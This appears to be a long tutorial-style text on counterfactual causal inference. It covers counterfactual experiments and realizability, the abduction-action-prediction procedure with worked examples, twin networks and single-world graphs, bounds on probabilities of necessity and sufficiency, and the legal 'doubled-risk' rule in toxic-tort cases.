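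An ordinary trial replaces people's choices with a coin flip, so it loses the information about what they would have chosen. In 2015, Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl described a way to keep that information. The experimenter records what each person is about to choose, then assigns an action at random. About half of the people who intended to take the treatment end up without it, and the recovery rate in that half is a direct estimate of P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1). In the numerical example it would be about 60%. The method works with any number of options, but it requires that people's stated intentions match what they would have done and that asking them does not affect the outcome.

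The intention is useful because it carries information about background factors that the experimenter cannot see. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) recounts Bareinboim's example of a casino gambler whose choices depend on how drunk they are. A gambler who notices that they intend to make a risky bet should reconsider. The paper adds that noticing an intention is less likely to help a computer program that has access to the code and inputs behind its own decisions, since it can examine their causes directly.

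Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a person who wants to limit their social media use and chooses each evening between a phone and a desktop computer. The platform exploits hidden preferences that also affect the choice of device. If the person follows their inclination, they stay within their limit on 65% of days. Choosing a device without regard to inclination raises this to 70%. Noting their inclination each evening and using whichever device has worked best on evenings when they felt that way raises it to 75%. It reaches 80% if they also log in on a randomly chosen device and consider the advertisements they see there before deciding which device to use for the evening.

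### Changing what a single mechanism receives

Recording intentions does not help with the speeding cameras, where the question is nested. An ordinary experiment that assigned drivers cars of different colours would not be enough either. Hidden factors, such as obstacles on the road, can affect both a car's speed and, by appearing in the footage, the ticket decision.

The audit team can solve this by digitally recolouring blue cars red in recorded footage. The speeds are still those of blue cars, so the share of recoloured cars that get a ticket is P(Y_(red, Z_blue) = 1 | X = blue). If no hidden factor links a car's colour to its speed or to the ticket decision, the same rate applies to cars in general. The natural direct effect is this rate minus the ticket rate when all cars are blue.

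The pixels that show the car's colour are a counterfactual mediator, a variable that carries the value of X to a later mechanism, which can recover X from it. Changing the mediator changes the value of X that the mechanism receives, without changing X itself or its effects elsewhere. The name on a job application can play this role for ethnicity if nothing else in the application reveals ethnicity.

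In a second example, which involves a joint distribution, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. It wants to know how often an applicant would pass the admission screening if the application indicated one race but fail the scholarship screening if it indicated another. These outcomes belong to different hypothetical worlds, but because different models produce them, the college can send the same application to both models under names that indicate different races and record both decisions.

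Raghavan and Bareinboim compare two ways of training such models to be fair. Nearly half of 1,000 simulated classifiers trained using only interventional measures of fairness still had a disparity above 5% on the counterfactual measure. When they trained on the counterfactual measure, nearly all met the requirement. The example assumes that an application reveals race only through the applicant's name.

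### What remains out of reach

A simple test shows whether an experiment could, in the best case, sample a distribution. The investigator lists every outcome in the distribution and every variable that helps produce those outcomes, along with the setting under which each is needed. If the same variable appears under two different settings, no experiment can sample the distribution. The college example passes because each model makes one decision. It would fail if a clerk, influenced by the name, first wrote a summary of each application and both models read only the summary. The clerk would have to write one summary for each name, but would already have read the application before writing the second.

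A query about Y_0 and Y_1 together always fails the test if X affects Y, because it involves the same case's Y under two settings of X. The shares of patients helped and harmed therefore cannot be measured directly, and neither can the probability of necessity. Raghavan and Bareinboim thus treat Holland's "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" as a consequence of the rule that each case goes through each mechanism only once.

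Passing the test does not guarantee that anyone can run the experiment. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) considers a diet that affects both body mass index and cholesterol. An experimenter could record what people would normally eat and then assign them a diet at random, but could not give a person one diet for its effect on body mass and another for its effect on cholesterol. The paper therefore distinguishes experiments that must send the same value to every downstream mechanism from those that can send a different value to each. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies this idea to systems that learn by trial and error. Given a list of possible experiments, its method discards counterfactual actions that are redundant or cannot be best, while keeping at least one optimal action.

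*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) examines what else can be calculated from data of this kind. Its algorithm finds a formula whenever the causal graph and the data determine the answer. In a simulated speeding-camera audit, ordinary experiments left a range of possible values for the nested ticket rate, but edited footage narrowed it to 0.686.

They also prove that if even an ideal experimenter could not sample a counterfactual distribution, then no combination of a causal graph and experimental data determines it exactly. The proof assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, so it does not apply to devices such as a light that is always on when its switch is on and off when its switch is off. Assumptions that go beyond the graph, for instance about the form of the equations, can also make an exact answer possible.

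Counterfactual data can still narrow the range of possible answers. In another simulation, a programme had to decide who should receive counselling for addiction. It scored the benefit according to whether counselling helped or harmed each type of participant. With ordinary data, the average benefit could be anywhere between -1.3 and 1.6, so it was unclear whether counselling everyone would be worthwhile. When the researchers also used data on who would normally have received counselling, the estimated benefit was between -2.5 and -0.1 for those people and between 5.7 and 11.6 for everyone else. The programme should therefore counsel only the people who would not normally have received it.

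*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) applies the realizability test to research planning. One of its examples has six possible sources of information. Five are experiments that someone could run, and the sixth is the share of people whom the treatment harms. No trial can measure this share, but researchers can set it to zero if they have good reason to assume the treatment harms nobody.

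## Calculating what would have happened from a known model

No trial can measure the share of patients whom a treatment harms, but we can calculate it from a complete structural causal model, which specifies every equation and the distribution of the background factors. With such a model, we can answer any counterfactual query about its variables in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

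### The three steps

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) present the steps as a general procedure in *Causal Inference in Statistics*. The procedure starts from a model, evidence e about a case, and a hypothetical action X = x.

| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | the original model and the evidence e | P(U \| e), the updated distribution of the background factors |
| Action | the original equations and the action X = x | altered equations, in which X is the constant x |
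| Prediction | P(U \| e) and the altered equations | the distribution of Y_x for a case with evidence e |

Abduction applies Bayes' rule. It discards every setting u of the background factors that would not have produced the evidence, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining settings so that they add up to 1. Prediction then solves the altered equations for each remaining setting and adds up the probabilities of those that give the outcome in question:

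P(Y_x = y | e) = the sum of P(u | e) over every u for which Y_x(u) = y

To calculate an interventional probability, we use the same action and prediction steps as for a counterfactual, but skip abduction and keep the original P(u) instead of P(u | e). The evidence in a counterfactual can contradict the action because abduction comes first. If a patient went untreated, we use that fact to update P(u) in the original model, and only then replace the equation for treatment.

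The action can change X by a rule instead of setting it to a constant. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of adding 5 mg/l of insulin to whatever level each patient already has. No single do(X = x) describes this, because patients end up at different levels, but the three steps still work if the new equation for X adds 5 to the value from the old one.

### A student's exam score

Their main worked example is an after-school programme that takes students by lottery. X is the time a student spends in the programme, H is the amount of homework the student does, and Y is the exam score. All three are in standard deviations above or below the average. The equations are:

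X ← U1

H ← 0.5X + U2

Y ← 0.7X + 0.4H + U3

The background factors are independent and average zero. One student has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would the score have been if the student had done twice as much homework?

Abduction solves the equations for this student's background factors:

U1 = 0.5

U2 = 1 - 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

U3 = 1.5 - 0.7 × 0.5 - 0.4 × 1 = 0.75

Action replaces the equation for H with H = 2. Prediction puts the student's own values into the equation for Y:

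Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90

The student would have scored 1.90 instead of 1.50. U2 does not appear in this last line because the action removed the only equation that contains it. X stays at 0.5 because extra homework does not change how long the student spent in the programme.

Two interventional questions sound similar and have different answers:

| Question | Evidence used | Answer |
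|---|---|---|
| What would the average score be if every student did H = 2? | none | 0.80 |
| What would it be among students with X = 0.5? | X = 0.5 | 1.15 |
| What would this student have scored with H = 2? | X = 0.5, H = 1, Y = 1.5 | 1.90 |

The average of 0.80 is 0.4 × 2, because X and U3 average zero across all students. Knowing that X = 0.5 adds 0.35, the direct contribution of the programme. The total, 1.15, is the best forecast for a new student who has spent the same time in the programme, will do H = 2 and has not yet sat the exam. The remaining 0.75 is U3, which covers everything else that lifts this student's score, such as talent or a good night's sleep, and which we can work out only from the exam result.

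Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show that a linear model allows a shortcut, which is to take the best estimate of Y given the evidence and add the effect of moving X from its estimated value to the imagined one. Here that gives 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 - 1) = 1.90. The shortcut works because each unit of homework adds 0.4 to every student's Y, so the evidence changes only the initial estimate of Y, not the effect of homework. It would fail if, for example, homework helped more the longer a student had spent in the programme.

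### A treatment that blinds one patient in a hundred

The same steps work for yes/no variables. Suppose that a treatment for an eye disease cures 99% of patients. The other 1% have a rare condition, and the treatment blinds them. Without treatment the pattern reverses: patients go blind within a day unless they have the condition, in which case they recover. With T for treatment, R for the rare condition and B for blindness, the equation is:

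B ← 1 if T = R, otherwise 0

The doctor cannot tell who has the condition, so the choice of treatment is independent of R. A patient receives the treatment (T = 1) and goes blind (B = 1). Abduction gives R = 1, because treated patients go blind only if they have the condition. Action sets T to 0. Prediction then gives B = 0, so this patient would not have gone blind without treatment.

Yet P(B = 1 | do(T = 0)) is 0.99, since 99% of patients lack the condition and would go blind without treatment. The risk of blindness under do(T = 1) is 0.01. The doctor therefore made the right decision on the information available, even though the treatment blinded this patient.

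The counterfactual answer implies that a laboratory test for the condition should come back positive for this patient. If the test takes longer than a day, the result arrives too late to guide treatment, but a reliable negative result would still show that the model is wrong.

The untreated risk of 0 comes from the equation for B. Trial results alone would not support it, because in another model with the same recovery rates, this patient would have gone blind with or without treatment. Balke and Pearl make the same distinction in *Counterfactual Probabilities*: a known distribution over the mechanisms gives exact answers, but the probabilities of the observed variables give only upper and lower limits, which require separate methods to calculate.

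### When several explanations fit the evidence

In both examples, the evidence determined the value of every relevant background factor. Often several values remain possible, and the answer is then a probability.

The course notes *Probabilistic Counterfactuals* use the example of a firing squad with two soldiers. The first shoots if the captain gives the order (C = 1) or if his nerves make him fire (N = 1). The second shoots only on the order. The prisoner dies if either soldier shoots. Given that the first soldier shot, would the prisoner have died if that soldier had not?

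Suppose that the captain gives the order half the time and that nerves strike a fifth of the time, independently of the order. There are four possible cases:

| C | N | Probability before the evidence | Probability after learning that the first soldier shot | Does the prisoner die if the first soldier does not shoot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/6 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2/3 | yes |
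| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/6 | yes |

The evidence rules out the top row. The other three rows had a total probability of 0.6, so abduction divides each of their probabilities by 0.6. The prisoner would have died in the bottom two, so the counterfactual probability of death is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. The interventional answer, P(death | do(first soldier does not shoot)), is 1/2, because it does not use the shot as evidence about the order.

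In the model, the prisoner would definitely have either died or survived. The figure of 5/6 measures our uncertainty about which, and further evidence can remove that uncertainty. If we learn that the second rifle was not fired, we can conclude that there was no order, and the probability falls to 0.

The answer for the student becomes uncertain in the same way if the school has lost every record except the exam score. Suppose the background factors are normally distributed and each variable has a standard deviation of 1. Students who score 1.5 then do 1.125 units of homework on average, so their expected score with H = 2 is 1.5 + 0.4 × (2 - 1.125) = 1.85. The scores individual students would have had vary around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.26.

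Abduction has to keep the joint distribution of the background factors, even if they were independent to begin with. Given that the first soldier shot, the probability of no order is 1/6 and the probability of no nerves is 2/3. Multiplying these would give a probability of 1/9 to having neither, but he would not have shot in that case. Habib, Belle and He (2026), in *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs*, describe the need to store this full distribution as a computational burden. With 30 yes/no background factors, there are more than a billion combinations. A program can avoid listing them all by drawing combinations at random, keeping those that reproduce the evidence and rerunning each one with the action, but this is slow when the evidence is rare.

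### Twin networks

Another way around the problem is to put the actual and imagined versions of a case into one model. Balke and Pearl, in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Counterfactual Queries*, introduced this construction, the twin network, in 1994. Ferreira (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning*, builds one as follows:

1. Draw the causal graph for the actual version of the case.
2. Draw a second copy for the imagined version.
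3. Connect both copies to the same background factors.
4. In the imagined copy, set the action variable to its new value and delete every arrow into it.

The investigator then enters the evidence in the actual copy and reads the outcome from the imagined copy. Any program that calculates ordinary conditional probabilities can do this without storing P(U | e) separately.

In the firing-squad network, observing that the first soldier shot makes it more likely that the order was given. Both copies share the background factor behind the order, so in the imagined copy the second soldier is also more likely to shoot and the prisoner is more likely to die. Nerves affect the first soldier only in the actual copy, because in the imagined one the intervention replaces the equation that made his shooting depend on them.

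Some software builds the second copy automatically. The statistics package bnlearn first turns a Bayesian network into a structural causal model by splitting each variable into a noise term and a deterministic equation, as its page *Interventions and counterfactuals* explains. The network alone does not determine these equations, so the counterfactual answers depend on which ones the conversion uses.

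Researchers also use causal graphs to see which variables are independent, but twin networks can mislead them. Suppose that family income affects both a student's time in the programme and the student's earlier grades, and that earlier grades affect the exam score. Among students with the same earlier grades, time in the programme is then independent of the score they would get under do(X = x). But the twin network contains an actual and an imagined copy of the earlier grades. The copies always have the same value, because the programme cannot change the past, but the graph shows them as separate variables, which leaves an apparent connection through the imagined copy. In Ferreira's example with this structure, the independence appears only after conditioning on both copies.

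Richardson and Robins argue in *Single World Intervention Graphs* that Pearl himself drew a wrong conclusion from a twin network, possibly by taking a connection of this kind as proof of dependence. The problem affects what people read off the graph, but probabilities calculated from the full set of equations are still correct.

### Single-world intervention graphs

Richardson and Robins propose a different graph, which needs only one copy. It splits the action variable into the value it takes naturally, which keeps the incoming arrows, and the value the intervention imposes, which keeps the outgoing arrows. Every variable downstream of the imposed value gets a new label marking it as a counterfactual outcome.

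For a treatment X and an outcome Y, the graph for do(X = 0) contains both X, the treatment that a person would choose, and Y_0, the person's outcome without treatment, so we can use it to study the effect on those who chose the treatment. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe a job-training scheme whose critics say that the people who enrol would have found work anyway. Suppose that work experience makes people more likely to enrol and more likely to find a job, and that nothing else affects both. The graph then shows that, among people with the same experience, enrolment is independent of Y_0. We can therefore use the outcomes of people who did not enrol to estimate what would have happened without the scheme to people with the same experience who did.

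If 60% of experienced people and 20% of inexperienced people find work without the scheme, and 80% of those who enrol are experienced, then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52% of enrollees would have found work without it. If only half of the population is experienced, the interventional answer, P(work | do(no training)), is 40%. Both calculations use the same hiring rates, but the first weights them by the mix of experience among enrollees and the second by the mix in the population.

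A single-world graph never contains Y_0 and Y_1 together. Richardson and Robins designed it this way so researchers could combine graphs with counterfactuals without accepting the untestable assumptions Robins had doubted.

The restriction matters for the student because the graph for do(H = 2) has no place for the actual score of 1.5. It contains only the student's time in the programme, the homework the student actually did, and the score with H = 2. Using all the evidence that the graph can hold gives an answer of 1.15. Adding the actual score, which a twin network includes, changes the answer to 1.90. For queries that span several worlds, Ferreira presents a successor to the twin network, the ancestral multi-world network, which includes only the variables that bear on the query and doesn't duplicate those that the action leaves unchanged.

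Habib and colleagues applied the single-world idea to ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. On randomly generated problems, their programs took about 65% as long as twin networks. They state in a theorem that the method gives the correct counterfactual probability for any evidence, but the published algorithm keeps only one copy of each outcome, the one after the intervention. In the eye example, it would treat the patient's actual blindness as blindness without treatment and return a risk of 1 instead of 0. The time saved therefore doesn't show how long it would take to answer questions that use the actual outcome as evidence.

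### Common mistakes

Skipping abduction replaces the individual with the average case. In the student example it gives 0.80, below the actual score of 1.5, which would suggest that extra homework does harm. *Methods for Causal Inference* (Khamseh, 2025) gives an everyday example. Someone waits 40 minutes for a drink in a crowded bar and wishes they had gone to another one. The other bar's usual wait is the wrong comparison, because the crowd may mean that bars are busy everywhere that night.

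A simulation can make a similar mistake if it generates new random values for the imagined version, because it then simulates a different case. For the player who bet on heads and lost, it would toss the coin again, and the result would be that guessing tails would have won half the time, even though the coin had landed tails. Background factors must keep their values even if they take effect after the action, as the coin toss does. A factor that the action could have changed isn't a background factor, and the model needs an equation for it.

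Running the calculation with the action that actually occurred often catches both errors, because under the consistency rule it must return the actual outcome. With H = 1, the three steps give the student's actual score of 1.5. Skipping abduction gives 0.40, and keeping X but redrawing U3 gives 0.75 on average.

The check does not catch the mistake of holding fixed a variable that the action would have changed. Suppose we ask what the student would have scored with X = 1, twice as much time in the programme. Homework would have risen to 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 = 1.25, and the score to 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.75 = 1.95. Keeping homework at its actual value of 1 would give 1.85, which leaves out the part of the effect that works through homework.

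Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show how the same mistake can hide an effect completely. In their model, a college education and work experience each raise a worker's skill by one level, and salary depends only on skill. Suppose salary is $40,000 per level, and half of the workers now at level 1 have only the education and half only the experience. If all of them had gone to college, the educated half would still be at level 1 and the experienced half would be at level 2, for an average salary of $60,000. If none of them had gone, the two halves would be at levels 0 and 1, for an average of $20,000. But an analyst who compares E[Y | do(college), skill = 1] with E[Y | do(no college), skill = 1] gets $40,000 both times and concludes that college makes no difference to pay.

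## Setting limits on the answer from data alone

Abduction requires knowing every equation in the model and the distribution of the background factors. An investigator who has only recovery rates or death rates cannot carry it out, but can still ask which answers the data allow. Among all the models that reproduce the data, a counterfactual probability has a smallest and a largest possible value, called its bounds. The bounds are sharp if the data allow both extremes, in which case only more data or further assumptions could narrow the range.

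### Necessity and sufficiency

In 1999 Pearl defined three "probabilities of causation" for a yes/no action X and a yes/no outcome Y:

| Probability of | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| necessity (PN) | P(Y_0 = 0 \| X = 1, Y = 1) | The action and the outcome both occurred. Would the outcome have been absent without the action? |
| sufficiency (PS) | P(Y_1 = 1 \| X = 0, Y = 0) | Neither occurred. Would the action have produced the outcome? |
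| necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | P(Y_1 = 1, Y_0 = 0) | How often does the outcome occur with the action but not without it? |

PN and PS can differ greatly. Almost nobody who has an allergic reaction after eating peanuts would have had it without them, so PN is close to 1. But few people who have not eaten peanuts would react if they did, so PS is close to 0. Courts usually need PN, because they ask whether a particular injury would have happened anyway. A health authority that wants to know how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people needs PS.

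PNS is the share of "helped" cases. A helped case shows the outcome if the action was taken and doesn't show it otherwise, which gives an equation that links all three:

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

### What a trial shows on its own

Let p1 be the chance of the outcome with the action and p0 the chance without it. A randomised trial estimates both. Since p1 is the share of "always" plus "helped" and p0 is the share of "always" plus "harmed", the share of "always" determines the other three:

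helped = p1 - always

harmed = p0 - always

never = 1 - p1 - p0 + always

No share can be negative. The share of "always" therefore cannot exceed p1 or p0, and it cannot be less than 0 or p1 + p0 - 1. Putting these limits into the first equation gives:

max(0, p1 - p0) ≤ helped ≤ min(p1, 1 - p0)

The lower bound holds because a treatment cannot raise the recovery rate by 10 percentage points without helping at least 10% of patients. The upper bound holds because helped patients are those who recover with the treatment but not without it, so they cannot outnumber either the patients who would recover with it or the patients who would fail to recover without it.

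The width of the interval is the largest possible share of "always" minus the smallest. If p1 + p0 is at most 1, the smallest share is 0 and the width is the smaller of p0 and p1. If p1 + p0 is more than 1, the width is the smaller of 1 - p0 and 1 - p1. In both cases, the width is the smallest of p0, p1, 1 - p0 and 1 - p1.

Two treatments with the same average effect can therefore leave very different amounts of uncertainty:

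| Recovery with treatment | Recovery without | Share helped | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10% to 50% | 40 points |
| 12% | 2% | 10% to 12% | 2 points |

In the second trial, only 2% of patients recover without treatment, so "always" and "harmed" patients together make up 2% of patients. Pairing the outcomes differently can therefore change the share of each type by at most 2 percentage points. The interval is widest when both recovery rates are 50%, as in models A and B, and it shrinks to a point when the outcome is certain under one of the actions.

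The interval for PN can be wide even when the interval for the share helped is narrow. When a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, PN is the share helped divided by p1. Suppose that 16 in 1,000 patients die with a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it. Because the outcome here is death, the "share helped" is the share of patients whom the drug kills. That share is between 2 and 16 in 1,000, an interval only 1.4 percentage points wide. For a patient who died in the treated arm, the probability that the drug was necessary for the death could be anywhere from 1/8 to 1.

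Outside the trial, even this lower bound may fail, because people who choose a drug can differ from those who do not. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) shows that, without further assumptions, trial results alone are compatible with any value of PN from 0 to 1 among people who chose for themselves. Records of those people's choices and outcomes, used alone, are also compatible with any value in that range. Combining the two sources can narrow the range considerably.

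### What people's own choices add

Let r be the overall rate of the outcome when people choose for themselves. If nobody could have the treatment, nothing would change for the people who would have declined it. Among those who would have chosen it, the "helped" would lose the outcome and the "harmed" would gain it. The difference r - p0 is therefore the share of the population who choose treatment and are helped, minus the share who choose it and are harmed, so at least r - p0 of the population must be helped. By the same reasoning, giving everyone the treatment can change the outcome only among those who would have declined it, so at least p1 - r must be helped.

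The records also give two new upper bounds. Helped people who chose the treatment have the outcome, and helped people who declined it do not, so the share helped cannot exceed P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0). Harmed people show the reverse pattern, which limits their share to P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1), and the share helped is always p1 - p0 more than the share harmed. Tian and Pearl's bounds on PNS combine all of these limits:

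PNS ≥ max(0, p1 - p0, r - p0, p1 - r)

PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 - p0, P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0), p1 - p0 + P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1))

For PN, only people who chose the treatment matter. The subtraction used earlier for the effect on those who chose treatment gives the rate at which they would have had the outcome without it. Applying the trial bounds within this group gives:

PN ≥ max(0, (r - p0) / P(X = 1, Y = 1))

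PN ≤ min(1, (1 - p0 - P(X = 0, Y = 0)) / P(X = 1, Y = 1))

The bounds on PS follow by exchanging the action with its absence and the outcome with its absence.

People's choices, like the recorded intentions described earlier, can carry information about background factors that also affect their response to treatment. Patients may know from experience that a drug disagrees with them, or a doctor may notice something that never enters the records. A trial loses this information because it assigns treatment at random. Suppose that a trial finds a 50% recovery rate in both arms. This result alone is consistent with any share helped from 0 to 50%. If everyone recovers when patients choose for themselves, then r is 1, and the share helped must be exactly 50%, because half of the patients need the treatment, the other half need to avoid it, and all of them choose correctly. If choices are unrelated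 to how patients respond, the records may add nothing.

*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) describes a hypothetical educational programme that has an average effect of zero but benefits between 12% and 23% of students. A trial alone could not produce the 12% lower bound, because p1 - p0 is zero. But the bound would follow if the success rate were 12 points higher when students chose whether to take part than when nobody took part.

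### Who would have died without the drug?

Tian and Pearl apply their bounds to an invented lawsuit. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died. His family claims that the drug killed him. The manufacturer points to a trial in which the drug barely changed the death rate. The family replies that the trial describes the average patient, while Mr A chose the drug himself and died after using it. They offer records of patients who made their own choices, half of whom took the drug.

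| Deaths per 1,000 | With or using the drug | Without or not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Records | 2 | 28 |

The records seem at first to help the manufacturer, because users died far less often than non-users. But the manufacturer wants the court to ignore the records, arguing that sicker patients may have been more or less likely to choose the drug. It also dismisses speculation about what would have happened as metaphysics.

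Since half of the patients were users, the overall death rate in the records is 15 per 1,000, and users who died make up 1 per 1,000 of all patients. The lower bound on PN is:

(0.015 - 0.014) / 0.001 = 1

PN can't exceed 1, so it is exactly 1. Every user who died would have survived without the drug.

To see why, we can work out how each group would have fared under the other action. The trial shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 in every 1,000 patients would die. Non-users died at a rate of 28 per 1,000 and make up half of the patients, so they already account for all 14. That leaves no deaths among the users. The same subtraction for the treated arm completes the table:

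| Deaths per 1,000 in each group | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 0 (calculated) | 2 (observed) |
| Non-users | 28 (observed) | 30 (calculated) |
| All patients | 14 (trial) | 16 (trial) |

The drug adds 2 deaths per 1,000 in both groups. Among non-users, these would be hard to distinguish from the 28 deaths that happen anyway, but among users there are no other deaths. Tian and Pearl attribute this to terminally ill patients avoiding the drug. The manufacturer was right that the choice of drug was related to how ill patients were, but the records are useful because of that relationship.

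In this example, the data show only that the probability of sufficiency, the chance that the drug would have killed a non-user who survived, is between 0.2% and 3.1%.

The conclusion about Mr A holds even if the records are confounded and the drug saves some people, but the trial and the records must describe the same population. If the trial had excluded some terminally ill patients, its untreated death rate would be too low. Suppose the true rate was 15 per 1,000 instead of 14. Then 2 in 1,000 users would have died without the drug, the same number as died with it, and the lower bound on PN would fall from 1 to 0. The drug must also have the same effect whether a patient chooses it or receives it in a trial, and being in the trial must not change a patient's chance of dying. Finally, as in any structural causal model, each patient's outcome under each action must be fixed.

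Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the figures and that the result assumes no sampling error. The second condition is hard to meet because a difference of 1 death per 1,000 in the untreated arm would change the lower bound on PN from 1 to 0. With 1,000 patients in that arm, the standard error of the death rate would be almost 4 per 1,000. Even with a million patients in each of the four groups, the lower bound would have a standard error of about 0.14.

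### The doubled-risk rule

Courts rarely have both kinds of data. In civil cases about toxic substances, a plaintiff usually has to show that an exposure "more likely than not" caused an illness. The evidence is often a relative risk, the rate of the illness among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. A reference guide on epidemiology that the Federal Judicial Center published for US judges in 1994 gives a relative risk above 2 as the threshold for meeting this standard. At exactly 2, the exposure is responsible for as many cases as all other causes combined, so the guide puts the chance that it caused any one exposed person's illness at 50%. By then, a substantial number of courts had accepted this reasoning.

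Tian and Pearl's bounds show which part of the rule is sound. If there is no confounding, the lower bound on PN is:

(p1 - p0) / p1 = 1 - 1/RR

A relative risk above 2 therefore puts PN above one half, but a relative risk below 2 does not put it below one half, because the upper bound is usually 1. With a relative risk of 1.5, PN could be anything from 1/3 to 1 if the illness is rare enough. It would exceed 1/3 if the exposure prevented the illness in some people while causing it in others, since the prevented cases would offset some of the caused ones. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, also says that a relative risk below 2 does not on its own show whether causation is more likely than not.

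Mr A's case would fail the courtroom test. The relative risk in the trial is 16/14, or about 1.14, for which the formula gives 12.5%, and in the records users died at one fourteenth of the rate of non-users. But the formula does not apply to him, because treated patients in the trial died at eight times the rate of patients who chose the drug, which shows confounding.

Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a different objection, that an exposure may bring an illness forward instead of adding a case that would never have occurred. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the harm would have happened later or not at all. Relative risk can entirely miss harm that would have happened later. In an example adapted from *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, two exposed people each have an unexposed twin who shows what would have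 happened without the exposure. One exposed person dies during the study, and their twin dies later but still before the study ends. The other pair survive. By the end, one of the two people in each group has died, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives a lower bound of 0, even though the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

PN has the same limitation as the response types it is based on. If the outcome is illness by the end of the study, PN does not measure the probability that the exposure made the illness happen sooner. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a later version of the judges' guide, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) accept the objection and add that epidemiological studies cannot distinguish acceleration from new cases for most chronic diseases of adulthood. If an exposure only accelerates a disease, the relative risk understates the probability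 that it did so, though a court may award lower damages. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* follows Greenland in concluding that a plaintiff does not need a relative risk above 2, except under restrictive biological assumptions.

A relative risk is also an average. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of about 1.5 could reflect a fivefold risk in 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. Without confounding, the lower bound on PN would be 80% for someone known to be in the first group and 9% for someone in the second. Ruling out other causes can also raise the probability that the exposure caused the illness. If genetics accounts for half of the background cases of a disease and a plaintiff's illness is not genetic, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough to make the exposure the more likely cause.

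Exposures can also interact. Green and colleagues give relative risks for lung cancer of about 10 for smoking, 5 for asbestos and 50 or more for both. If the combined figure is 50, removing smoking would cut the relative risk from 50 to 5, which implies a PN of at least 90% for smoking. Removing asbestos would cut it from 50 to 10, which implies a PN of at least 80% for asbestos. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because many of these cancers require both exposures, so a court would be wrong to treat them as shares of a single whole.

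US courts disagree about whether to require a relative risk of 2. In one case cited by Green and colleagues, a federal court in New Jersey declined to treat the figure as a "password" and weighed it with the other evidence. The UK Supreme Court discussed a similar test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* but did not need it to decide the appeal. The judges differed on the test, and Laleng and Feeny (2021), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, report that later cases still refer to it.

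### Computing narrower bounds

Tian and Pearl find their bounds by linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. They divide each of the four response types into people who would choose the action and people who would not, which gives eight unknown shares. The trial results and the records fix some sums of these shares. A computer program by Alexander Balke then derives formulas for the smallest and largest values of PNS, PN or PS, so nobody has to solve the problem again for each new dataset.

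More complicated causal graphs can require polynomial constraints, which are harder to solve. Some algorithms search for models that fit the data and report the range of answers they find. This range can be too narrow if the search misses the extreme models. Maringgele compared bounding methods on thousands of simulated datasets and released the methods in one software package, CausalBoundingEngine. The thesis also takes a method that limits how much information the hidden confounders can carry and extends it to the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). This can give tighter bounds when confounding is weak.

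Information about people before they receive the treatment can narrow the bounds without any new assumption about how the treatment works. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives bounds that use such covariates by calculating them within each subgroup, or stratum, and averaging them according to the size of the strata. In the earlier blood test example, the recovery rate across all patients is 50% both with and without treatment, so the share helped is between 0 and 50%. Among the half who test negative, 90% recover with treatment and 10% without, so between 80% and 90% are helped. Among the half who test positive, 10% recover with treatment and 90% without, so between 0 and 10% are helped. Averaging the bounds for the two halves narrows the range for all patients to between 40% and 50%.

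The lower bound rises so much because the treatment raises recovery in one stratum and lowers it in the other, and these effects offset each other in the overall average. If the treatment raised recovery by the same amount in every stratum, this lower bound would not change. Gains in real data can be modest. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation from combined experimental and observational data* (Deja, 2026) cites a study of 192 breast-cancer patients in which stratification lowered the upper bound on PNS from 23.7% to 16.8% and left the lower bound at zero.

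Using more covariates soon leaves too few people in each stratum. Deja describes a simulation with 15 yes/no traits, which allow 32,768 combinations. Even with five million people in the trial data and five million in the records, only 529 combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both. Deja's method groups people into a few strata that preserve as much information as possible about their choices and outcomes. With 1,500 simulated participants, it narrowed the limits 80% to 85% as much as the full set of covariates would have.

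The method uses a type of study that also avoids the main weakness of the argument about Mr A. The study first assigns people at random to one of two groups. In one group, a second random draw determines who gets the treatment, and in the other, people choose for themselves. The trial results and the records therefore come from the same population by design. The method must still assume that receiving a treatment by choice has the same effect as receiving it by assignment.

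### Sampling error at the bounds

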